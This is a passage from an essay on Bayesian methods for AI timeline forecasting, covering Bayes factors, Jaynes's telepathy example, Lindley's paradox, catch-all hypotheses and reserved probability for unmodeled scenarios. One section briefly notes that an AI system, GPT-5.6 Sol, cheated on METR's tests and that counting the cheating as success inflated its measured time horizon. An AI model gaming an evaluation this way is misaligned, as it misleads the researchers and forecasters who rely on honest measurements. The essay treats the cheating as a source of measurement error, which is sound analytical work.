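Suppose an AI system does something that has a probability of 0.003 under a forecaster's current timeline model and 0.3 under a rival model in which progress is much faster. The Bayes factor is 0.3/0.003, or 100 in favor of the rival. If the forecaster initially gave the rival a 5% chance, its odds rise from 1 to 19 to 100 to 19, which is a probability of about 84%.

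Another forecaster gave the rival a probability of only 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999. The same event raises the odds to 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. This forecaster can still reasonably keep their model, even though it gave the event only a 1-in-333 chance. A second, independent event of the same kind would multiply the odds by 100 again and raise the rival's probability to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 99%.

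A second surprising event can add much less evidence if it is not independent of the first. If the second event is a high score by the same system on a similar test, the current model might give it a probability of 0.5 once the first has happened, and the rival 0.8. The second Bayes factor is then only 1.6, which raises the rival's probability from 1% to 1.6%.

Few people know whether their prior for very fast progress is 1% or 0.01%. The statistician I. J. Good suggested working backward from imagined results. A forecaster can ask how many independent events, each 100 times as likely under very fast progress as under their current model, would leave them undecided between the two. If the answer is one, their prior is about 1 in 100, and if it is two, about 1 in 10,000.

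With the standard error of 0.69 doublings used earlier, METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 favors a four-month doubling time over the 207-day trend by about 25 to 1. A forecaster who started with 5% on the four-month doubling time would therefore end at 57%. A Bayes factor of 100 would take the forecaster to 84%, but a p-value of 0.003 does not imply a factor that large. Even a rival that predicted the measurement exactly would be favored by only 44 to 1.

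### Hypotheses that surprising data revive

A forecaster can usually omit a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in 10,000 without harm. The omission starts to matter when every included hypothesis gives the data a probability thousands of times lower than the omitted one does. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*.

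Two researchers reported an experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a 20% chance of being right each time. Chance alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, plus or minus 77, but she got 9,410. That result is about 10¹³⁶ times more likely if telepathy let her guess correctly 25.4% of the time than if she was guessing by pure chance. Jaynes's prior probability for telepathy was about one in 10 billion, but if telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, he would still have had to be practically certain that she was telepathic.

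Jaynes was not convinced, because other explanations could produce the same report. Somebody might have kept careless records, Stewart might have been playing a trick with a small mirror, or the researchers might have left out her bad days or invented the data. Jaynes grouped these together as "deception". Each explains the score about as well as telepathy does, so the data barely change the odds between them, and he thought each was more probable than telepathy before seeing the data. If we assume, for illustration, a prior of one in 1,000 for deception, its posterior is close to 100%, and the posterior for telepathy is about one in 10 million. A more impressive score would strengthen the case for deception as well as for telepathy.

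A surprising AI result can revive the same sort of explanation. A system may score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers, which researchers call contamination. The scoring program may accept wrong solutions, or the system may find a way to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Suppose that in the example above there is a 10% chance of some such fault, and that a faulty test produces the event with probability 0.3, whatever the real speed of progress. The event's probability under the current model is then

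0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0327

and the Bayes factor falls from 100 to about 9.

| Chance that the test is faulty | Bayes factor for the fast rival | Rival's probability, from 5% | Rival's probability, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 50 | 73% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 33% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 2 | 9% | 0.02% |

With a 10% chance of a fault, the Bayes factor stays below 10 even if the event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the current model. METR got a 270-hour horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting its cheating as success, and that result multiplied L by 19 million. If a forecaster gives even a 1% chance that cheating explains such a result, and thinks cheating would produce it as easily as real ability, the result should multiply the odds by no more than about 100.

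A different test helps, but repeating the flawed one doesn't, because the same fault would recur. If the fast rival's probability has reached 33% and a system then produces a second, equally surprising result on a test with only a 0.1% chance of a fault, that probability rises to about 98%. This is why private tasks and outside evaluators are so useful to a forecaster.

Jaynes warned that disbelief of this kind can be consistent and still wrong. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. When Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst reported a signal analysis method that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, colleagues initially didn't believe them. They won acceptance by giving away their programs so doubters could try the method on their own data. A forecaster who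 blames every surprising score on contamination could dismiss real progress for years. It helps to write down the probability of a fault before seeing the score, and to lower it when audits find nothing.

### Finding a rival in the first place

A Bayes factor can only compare hypotheses that somebody has proposed. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (Robert, 2022) lists as one of the Bayes factor's defects that it cannot show when all the proposed models fit badly. *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, illustrates this with a murder. A trace of aftershave on the candlestick points to the butler rather than the maid. Fingerprints and DNA then count equally against both, so the Bayes factor between them stays the same, even though neither is a good suspect.

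Box and Gelman disagree with Jeffreys about whether to check a model without a stated rival. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) give the strongest argument for such checks in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, which is that checking and revising models are crucial parts of statistical practice that lie outside Bayesian confirmation theory. They say the view that Bayesian inference is all there is to learning from data has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking any of them, and in the worst cases has discouraged checks altogether.

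The forecaster who considered only doubling times of seven and twelve months, and became increasingly confident in seven, needed both a model check and a Bayes factor. The check shows how far the measurements exceed both predictions, which suggests a shorter doubling time. Once the forecaster adds that shorter time as a hypothesis, a Bayes factor can compare it with the other two.

The data that suggested a rival are poor evidence for it, though. Under Mayo's severity requirement (*Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, 2025), data support a hypothesis only if they come from a test that would probably have exposed the hypothesis if it were false. By that standard, the METR data that suggested a four-month doubling time can't support it, for much the same reason that Ville's guarantee didn't strictly apply to that hypothesis.

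Jeffreys wrote that a Bayes factor in favor of a rival does not establish the rival, which must survive comparison with further alternatives before anyone uses it for prediction. He told scientists to note discrepancies that might need attention, but he rejected dropping a law because of a failed check alone. Jeffreys and Box can both be right, because a failed check is a good reason to look for another model even while the forecaster still has to use the old one.

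### Vague rivals and Lindley's paradox

Anyone can invent a rival hypothesis that fits the data perfectly once the data are in. After 100 coin flips, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to land in exactly that sequence gives the data a probability of 1, against 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a fair coin. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses, one for each sequence, and before the flips there was no reason to prefer any of them. Averaged over all of them, the probability of the observed sequence is also 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the Bayes factor between "the coin was bound to land in some particular sequence" and "the coin is fair" is exactly 1.

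The same averaging penalizes any model that spreads its prior widely. The next table compares the 207-day trend with the hypothesis that growth is faster, with equal probability on every rate, in doublings per year, from the trend up to some limit. The measurement is again METR's figure for Opus 4.6, and the p-value against the trend is 0.003 in every row.

| Fastest doubling time the rival allows | Bayes factor for the rival |
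|---|---|
| Two months | 19 |
| One month | 8 |
| One week | 1.6 |
| One day | 0.22 |

The last rival loses to the trend by about 4.5 to 1, even though the same measurement made the trend look very doubtful. Most of the rival's prior probability is on absurdly fast growth, which fits the measurement far worse than the trend does. Making the fast-progress rival as vague as possible, in an effort to be open-minded, therefore makes it almost impossible for that rival to beat the trend.

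The sample size can produce the same reversal. Suppose the current model says that the true value of some quantity is exactly θ₀, and *n* measurements have an average that is *t* standard errors from θ₀. The rival says that the true value follows a normal distribution around θ₀, with the same standard deviation as a single measurement. Robert gives the Bayes factor in favor of the current model as:

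B = √(1 + n) × exp(−n t² / (2(1 + n)))

If *t* is 1.96, the two-sided p-value is 0.05 whatever the sample size, but B keeps growing.

| Number of measurements | p-value | Bayes factor for the current model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 147 |

This is Lindley's paradox, named after Dennis Lindley's 1957 paper. With 10,000 measurements, the standard error is a hundredth of a single measurement's standard deviation, so an average 1.96 standard errors from θ₀ is still very close to it. Most of the values that the rival allowed fit the data poorly, which lowers the rival's average likelihood. A rival that predicted the exact observed average in advance would be favored over the current model by 6.8 to 1 at every sample size.

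*History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2022) shows that Jeffreys understood this by 1936. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935), he had already complained that scientists judged significance by a rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error. His own tests required a larger multiple as the sample grew. In the formula above, the data support the two hypotheses equally at about 2.2 standard errors with 100 measurements and 3.0 with 10,000.

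Timeline forecasters have a few dozen measurements at most, so the width of the rival hypothesis's prior will usually matter more than the sample size. Robert notes that as data accumulate, the prior keeps affecting a Bayes factor for a long time, whereas its effect on estimates within a single model fades. Reports of a Bayes factor for fast progress should therefore state what range of growth rates the rival's prior covered and show how the result changes with a narrower or wider range.

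A p-value and a Bayes factor tend to agree when the rival makes a definite prediction near the observed result. They can disagree when the rival is vague, as in the tables above, when it predicts the surprising result no better than the current model does, or when the current model is itself vague. Suppose a forecaster's model gives the next time horizon a standard deviation of three doublings, and a rival with the same median gives it half a doubling. If the measurement lands on the shared median, the one-sided p-value is 0.5, which is no evidence against the current model, but the Bayes factor favors the rival by 6 to 1. After three such results, the combined Bayes factor is 216 to 1.

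## The catch-all hypothesis

A Bayes factor can strongly favor one of two stated hypotheses even when both are false. The catch-all hypothesis, that none of the stated hypotheses is true, covers that possibility. Including it is a way to apply Cromwell's rule to hypotheses nobody has thought of yet.

### The missing term in Bayes' rule

P(E), the denominator of Bayes' rule, sums prior times likelihood over every hypothesis. If the stated hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ might all be false, the sum needs one more term, for the catch-all C:

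P(E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + ... + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) × P(E | C)

A forecaster who leaves out the last term has set P(C) to zero.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how leaving out a hypothesis can mislead. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for Salmonella, each with a paper strip. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one. If she started with even odds, Bayes' rule makes her practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But she has not considered that the strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

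If she had kept 1% for the catch-all and split the rest evenly between her two hypotheses, her conclusion would depend on P(E | C), the probability of five positive tests if neither hypothesis is true.

| P(E \| C) | Catch-all after the tests | Careless kitchen after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 1/32 | 66% | 34% |
| 1/1000 | 6% | 94% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ (same as a careless kitchen) | 2% | 98% |

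She has no basis for choosing a row, because the catch-all includes hypotheses under which five positives were certain and others under which they were impossible. Averaging over them requires a weight for each, and nobody can assign weights to hypotheses that haven't been listed.

She could treat all 32 possible outcomes of the five tests as equally likely, which gives the 1/32 in the table. But this is the same as the specific hypothesis that each test is a fair coin flip, so she would need a new catch-all for the remaining hypotheses. In a timeline model, the result would also depend on whether the forecaster spread the probability evenly over hours of time horizon or over doublings.

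The catch-all's likelihood is unknown but can't exceed 1, which limits how much the evidence can raise its probability when the stated hypotheses predicted that evidence well. Davidson's central case gave 64 years without AGI a probability of 82%. If a forecaster had put 99% on that case and 1% on a catch-all, those years could have raised the catch-all to 1.2% at most. The limit doesn't help when the stated hypotheses predicted the evidence badly, or when the evidence is a long and detailed record, since even a true hypothesis gives any exact record a tiny probability.

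### Working without the likelihood

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all hypothesis as a sign of an open mind. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, he wanted numerical priors for the stated hypotheses but none for the catch-all. This avoids inventing a number, but the stated hypotheses share whatever probability the catch-all does not have. If nobody says how much that is, a forecaster can't give AGI by 2036 a probability of 8%, only 8% of an unknown total.

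Wesley Salmon, also a philosopher, proposed in 1990 that scientists compare only the theories they have. Dividing one posterior by another cancels P(E), so the ratio doesn't depend on the catch-all's likelihood. The inspector can therefore say that a careless kitchen is more than three million times as probable as a careful one. She would be correct, but if she acts on this she may shut down a clean restaurant. A ratio between two timeline models likewise doesn't show whether both are wrong, and someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI by 2036 needs the probability that it will arrive by then.

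In a 1992 book on Bayesian philosophy of science, John Earman discussed giving the catch-all a definite probability and "shaving off" part of it for each new theory, which leaves the older theories' probabilities unchanged. One of his worries was that later theories get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory gets half of what remains, the first gets 5% and the tenth gets about 0.01%, a roughly 500-fold difference that depends only on the order in which people thought of the theories. He also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes the whole space of possibilities.

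### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a further difficulty with theories proposed after the evidence is in. Once a forecaster has updated on some evidence, they are certain of it, so updating on it again changes nothing. Old evidence therefore seems unable to support a new theory, yet the five positive tests clearly support the idea that the strips were contaminated.

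Wenmackers and Romeijn's answer, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, comes in two versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x, and both stay as symbols without values. Each stated hypothesis then has the prior

P(Hᵢ) = (1 − τ) × P(Hᵢ | list)

where "list" stands for the assumption that one of the stated hypotheses is true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the forecaster splits τ into a prior for the newcomer and a smaller τ for the remaining catch-all. They then work out what the newcomer's posterior would be if it had been on the list before the evidence came in. The unknown symbols cancel in any comparison between stated hypotheses.

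The inspector can now add the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, which gives five positives a probability of 1. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, then after five positives contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Adding this hypothesis doesn't change the odds between the careless and the careful kitchen.

In the "silent" version, the forecaster never mentions the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the list. A new hypothesis gets a posterior w directly, and the old ones shrink to make room:

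P(Hᵢ | new list) = (1 − w) × P(Hᵢ | old list)

This is simpler, but the forecaster can choose w without regard to the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend using the silent version while the list of hypotheses is stable and the vocal version whenever it changes.

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's first worry by never giving τ a value, and they admit that it returns as soon as somebody does. They also accept that their method only tells people what to believe on the supposition that one of the stated hypotheses is true. A timeline forecaster using it would report "8% by 2036, if one of my models is right" without giving a probability that one of them is right. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision about when to look for a new hypothesis outside their framework, although they note that very low likelihoods under every stated hypothesis will usually prompt it. The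 checks that Box and Gelman recommend could guide that decision.

In ordinary Bayesian updating, a forecaster who gives the true hypothesis some weight is guaranteed that their forecasts will eventually merge with its forecasts. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) found that open-minded Bayesianism loses this guarantee. People may keep proposing false hypotheses made to fit the data so far, and each new one can displace the true hypothesis before fresh data refute it.

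The paper's repair removes the advantage of hindsight. A new hypothesis gets a prior from the reserve, but its likelihood for past data is set equal to the probability the forecaster had given those data, so the past data don't change its weight. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a weight of one third, that weight is still one third after she takes the five positives into account. A sixth positive raises it to 71% and a seventh to 93%.

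This rule is strict. It ignores the five strip results even though the idea of contaminated strips was not tailored to them, which wastes good evidence. But a timeline forecaster who first thinks of a four-month doubling time after seeing METR's 2025 measurements has a weaker case for counting them, because the forecaster chose it from many possible doubling times and curves to fit those measurements. Counting only later releases delays the forecaster by a few months, which seems reasonable.

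### Unconceived alternatives

How much weight the catch-all deserves depends on how often people fail to think of the true hypothesis. In *La théorie physique* (1906), Duhem observed that two rival hypotheses in physics, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry, never exhaust the possibilities. His example was the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves, and he asked why it might not be something else. Physicists later concluded from quantum theory that light behaves as neither a classical particle nor a classical wave.

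Kyle Stanford turned this into a general argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which works only if the truth is among the candidates. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well, and that later scientists accepted. Several of his cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that the cells of the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs. In Stanford's account, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

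Critics have questioned whether the failures of past scientific theories cast doubt on current ones. Responding to pessimistic arguments from the history of science in general, Ludwig Fahrbach argued that most scientific work is recent, because its volume has grown exponentially, and that the best theories have been stable in recent times. If so, nineteenth-century failures are a poor sample. Anjan Chakravartty argued that an unconceived alternative poses little threat to current theories if their best-supported parts would survive its discovery.

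Fahrbach's reply doesn't help timeline forecasters much, because their models are a few years old and have already changed a good deal. Chakravartty's reply fits these models better, because the link between effective compute and ability in biological anchors survived when faster algorithmic progress moved the model's date by many years. Yudkowsky was arguing from unconceived alternatives when he criticized that model on the grounds that some unknown approach to AI would make it irrelevant. Stanford's argument gives forecasters a reason to expect surprises, but no way to know whether those surprises will bring AGI sooner or later.

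### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for people who discover a possibility that was not on their list. Ordinary updating removes possibilities that the evidence rules out. Their rule covers the opposite case, in which the list grows, and they named it reverse Bayesianism. If s and s′ are any two old possibilities, and P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, then

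P₀(s) / P₀(s′) = P₁(s) / P₁(s′)

Suppose a person believes that an urn holds 70 black and 30 white marbles, and then sees someone pour in an unknown number of red ones. This gives no information about the ratio of black to white, so that ratio should stay at 7 to 3. If the person now assigns a 20% probability to drawing a red marble, the probability of drawing black falls to 56% and white to 24%.

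The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that it leaves the revised probabilities partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow them. The probability left for things still unknown can also move either way, because a discovery may mean there is one fewer unknown possibility or suggest that there are many more. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the model to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

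In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian practice of changing beliefs no more than new information requires can extend from new facts to new ideas. According to the abstract of a talk Stefánsson gave at Stockholm University, they argue that keeping the ratios between the probabilities of existing hypotheses is not a fitting rule in general, and that the arguments for it are not compelling. They defend a more restricted principle.

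Keeping the ratios fixed can go wrong in AI forecasting. A forecaster gave very fast progress a 5% chance, then saw a test result that raised it to 84%. Suppose it only now occurs to them that the test might have been faulty, and that they would have given this a 10% chance beforehand. As an earlier calculation showed, very fast progress should then have only a 33% chance. The odds between fast progress and the current model fall from about 5 to 1 in favor to 2 to 1 against, although no new result has come in. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 5 to 1. The red marbles did not bear on black and white, but a faulty test explains away the evidence that had separated the two old hypotheses. The ratio between two hypotheses should therefore stay the same after a new idea only if the idea has no bearing on the evidence for either.

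It is also hard to decide which ratios are the old ones. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to doubling times of seven and twelve months, and a colleague suggests that the doubling time might be shrinking from seven months.

| How the forecaster treats the new idea | Steady seven months | Speeding up from seven months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a third hypothesis | 40% | 20% | 40% |
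| As a version of "seven months" | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Both rows give the new idea 20% and preserve a ratio. The first keeps steady seven months as probable as twelve months, and the second keeps the whole seven-month family as probable as twelve months. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Anna Mahtani's counterexamples by arguing that people must settle how the new possibility fits with the existing ones before they can use a rule such as reverse Bayesianism to assign probabilities.

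Schipper (2025) goes further and lets people drop their old prior. In his model, a person holds several priors, has a degree of confidence in each, and uses the one they trust most. When they become aware of something new, they revise every prior, and their confidence in each, in a way that preserves ratios. They may then trust a different prior most, so to an observer they no longer seem to preserve ratios. This is closer to what a forecaster does when replacing a model.

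### How people revise beliefs after a surprise

Two experiments tested whether people keep the ratios in practice. In the first, reported in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2023), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues had 344 students in Germany watch 20 draws from an urn of 60 balls, 24 worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. The students did not know these numbers. They estimated the share of each prize under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers, and their estimates did not have to add up to 100%. Any shortfall counted as the probability they left for prizes they had not seen.

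The experimenters then brought out a second, hidden urn with 15 balls, drew one to show its value (15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others) and emptied its contents into the first urn. The students estimated everything again. To avoid deceiving anyone, Becker and colleagues ran the surprise in two forms. Some students heard that the first urn contained exactly two prizes, but the surprise did not affect the payment for the estimates they had already made. For the others it did affect the payment, but they had heard beforehand that new balls might be added.

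On average, the students barely changed the ratio between their probability estimates for the two old prizes. The true ratio was 0.67, and the average change ranged from −0.04 to 0.02 across the four groups. The estimates themselves fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for the 80-token prize, where the correct fall was 8, and by 11 to 14 points for the other, where the correct fall was 12. In the forewarned group that saw a 375-token ball, the average change in the ratio was tiny, but 61 of 100 students moved it in one direction and 29 in the other.

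Most students gave the catch-all no probability. Before the surprise, only 10 of the 344 left any for a prize they had not seen, and afterwards 44 did. The 193 forewarned students had heard that the second urn contained new "prizes", in the plural, and had seen only one, but just 27 of them left any probability for another.

In the second experiment, 174 students in Britain drew 30 times from each of four virtual urns of 100 marbles. Nobody told them which colors to expect, and after each draw they gave a probability for each color seen so far and one for any other color. Again, a new color did not systematically change the ratios among the old colors' probabilities. This evidence is weaker because many students left their answers unchanged, possibly because a button on the screen filled in their previous answers. In one task, this happened in 93 of 252 comparisons.

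These students did reserve some probability for unseen colors. The amount shrank as they drew more marbles and saw more colors, and Becker and colleagues report that about a third still expected an unseen color after the last draw. But when a new color appeared, its probability and the remaining reserve added up to more than the previous reserve, which breaks the rule behind shaving off. Psychologists call this unpacking. People give a vague category less probability than they give its parts once somebody names them. Forecasters who do the same will set their reserve too low, and will discover this only when an unlisted possibility turns up.

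The right answer was easy to find in both experiments because the old balls stayed in the urn. The published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a situation where a complete change of regime is possible, and people there eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different view. Forecasters usually disagree about whether a surprise in AI is more like extra balls or a change of regime. A new benchmark result leaves most of the old evidence in place, but AI systems that do most AI research might not.

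### Davidson's weight on "AGI is impossible"

Davidson's trial model contains what looks like a catch-all hypothesis, that AGI is impossible. All his other rules imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep investing in it, so he tried giving impossibility an initial weight of 20%. If AGI is impossible, each year without it has a probability of 1, so the weight on impossibility grows with every year that AGI fails to arrive. The next table shows the results for calendar-year trials starting in 1956, with one virtual success.

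| First-trial probability of the other rule | Weight on "impossible" in 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036 with that weight | AGI by 2036 with no weight on "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

In the last row, the 1/10 rule had given 64 years of failure a probability of only 12%, so the weight on "impossible" becomes

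0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 67%

The other 33% still implies an 18% chance of AGI by 2036, and a third of 18% is 5.9%. So a forecaster who started out thinking AGI was easy ends up with a lower forecast than one who started at 1/100.

Davidson calls updates of this size implausibly large. He treats them as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and weaker evidence against those above 1/100, rather than treating the 67% as a discovery about AGI. Adding another hypothesis supports his reading. If the initial weights are 20% on "impossible" and 40% each on 1/10 and 1/300, then in 2020 "impossible" has 35% of the weight and 1/300 has 57%. "Impossible" reached 67% before because it was the only alternative to a rule that had predicted badly. Telepathy would have gained weight for the same reason in Jaynes's example if chance had been the only other hypothesis.

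A real catch-all would have an unknown likelihood, so the table could not exist. "AGI is impossible" has a known likelihood because it implies that AGI will not arrive in any year. It is one more stated hypothesis, and we would still need a catch-all beside it. Davidson also uses it as a stand-in for other pessimistic views. In his overall estimate, he raised its weight to allow for the possibility that AGI needs so many separate achievements that a century of effort would almost certainly not be enough.

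All of this covers surprises in one direction. The model counts only the absence of AGI, so the weight on "impossible" would have risen over the five years to the end of 2025, even though AI systems improved quickly. It would have gone from 67% to 68% alongside the 1/10 rule and risen by a fraction of a point alongside the 1/300 rule.

Adding an optimistic alternative doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that at the start of 2021 a forecaster gives 20% to a new rule under which the trials begin that year with a first-trial probability of 1/10, and 80% to Davidson's central rule. The probability of five years without AGI is 64% under the new rule and 99% under the central one, so the new rule drops to 14% by the end of 2025. In this model, a hypothesis of fast progress loses weight every year until AGI arrives, when the forecast is no longer useful. It could gain weight earlier only from evidence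 that the model leaves out, such as time horizons.

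## How much probability to keep for unmodeled scenarios

The catch-all hypothesis has no definite likelihood, so a forecaster who wants a single probability for AGI by a given date has to use judgment to choose how much probability to keep outside the explicit model, called the reserved probability, and what to predict for the scenarios it covers.

### When the argument may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. That number assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the event and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is:

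P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

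The same formula works for a timeline model. Suppose a model gives AGI by some date a probability of 1%, the forecaster trusts the model at 80%, and they would give that date 30% if the model is wrong. Then

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.068

The total probability is 6.8%, of which 6 percentage points come from the reserve for unmodeled scenarios. Doubling the model's estimate from 1% to 2% would raise the total only to 7.6%, but changing the forecaster's judgment of either the reserve's size or the event's probability within it can change the total several-fold.

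| Trust in the model | Reserve gives the date 5% | Reserve gives the date 30% | Reserve gives the date 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 30.5% |

Ord and colleagues call a theory or model adequate if it predicts the relevant features at the precision the question requires, which is what "sound" means here. If "sound" meant literally true, every timeline model would have zero probability of being sound, because all of them are misspecified in the strict sense. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for predicting electron orbitals. Similarly, the coding error that moved the AI 2027 median by nine months would matter to someone planning the next two years, but not to someone choosing between the 2030s and the 2050s.

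They split soundness into three parts: the background theory (T), the model built from it (M) and the calculations (C).

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and how it conducts heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The predicted yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was wrong because of the model. The bomb's designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

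The theory behind a timeline model might be that effective compute drives ability, and the model might include a particular curve for time horizons. If a forecaster gives 90% to the theory, 90% to the model given the theory, and 98% to the calculations, their trust in the whole is about 79%. Even 80% trust in a timeline model therefore requires high confidence in every part.

Even 98% for the calculations may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription. They also cite audits that found errors in most of the working spreadsheets examined. The risk of error also grows with the length of an argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed about 30 steps. With a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, an argument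 of that length would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the probability kept for unmodeled scenarios. If two models each have a 20% chance of failing independently, there is a 4% chance that both fail. But timeline models often share data and assumptions. The successive AI 2027 models both extended METR's trend, so a fault in METR's measurements would affect both.

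### What to predict if the model fails

Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A) the hardest term to estimate. A natural starting point is the probability the forecaster would have given X without the model. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses this idea to limit how far an argument can lower someone's probability for an event. If they are 99% confident in the argument, it can lower that probability by a factor of at most 100, however tiny the probability it calculates. Similarly, a model the forecaster trusts at 80% can lower their earlier probability by a factor of at most five. If they gave AGI by the date a 30% probability before seeing the model, they should give it at least 6% afterwards.

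This starting point treats the model's failure as uninformative, but a model usually fails for a reason. The forecaster can go through the ways it might fail and average over them. Suppose they think that half of the failures would come from progress being faster than the model allows, in which case AGI by the date has a 50% chance. A quarter would come from some obstacle that rules the date out, and for the last quarter they have no idea and say 20%. The average is

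0.5 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.30

The 30% is still a judgment, but another person can now dispute its parts.

### Evidence on omitted causes

People tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. One version had seven branches: battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group saw a version with three branches missing.

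People with the shorter diagram should have put cars from the three missing branches under "all other problems", but they put far too few there. For example, if people with the full diagram put 30 cars in those branches and 10 under "other", people with the shorter diagram should put about 40 under "other". Fischhoff and colleagues found this shortfall in both students and experienced garage mechanics. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely.

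Someone reading a timeline model is in much the same position, because the model lists its anchors or trial definitions and it takes effort to think of anything else. But the mechanics already knew about faulty starters and only failed to think of them, whereas nobody has seen AGI arrive. The experiment doesn't measure how much probability to add for causes nobody has thought of, so correcting only for people's neglect of known causes would probably still leave too little probability for unmodeled scenarios.

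### Evidence on error ranges

Another way to estimate how much probability to reserve is to count how often the truth has fallen outside experts' stated ranges. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, did this for quantities such as the speed of light and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They defined a "surprise index", the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 standard deviations from the earlier result. The index would be 2% if errors were normally distributed and the stated uncertainties were accurate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it was between about 10% and 40%. They also report that when people give 98% ranges for checkable quantities, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside.

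*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations, where a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the predicted share. These figures leave out the worst mistakes, because Shlyakhter dropped pairs that differed by ten standard deviations or more.

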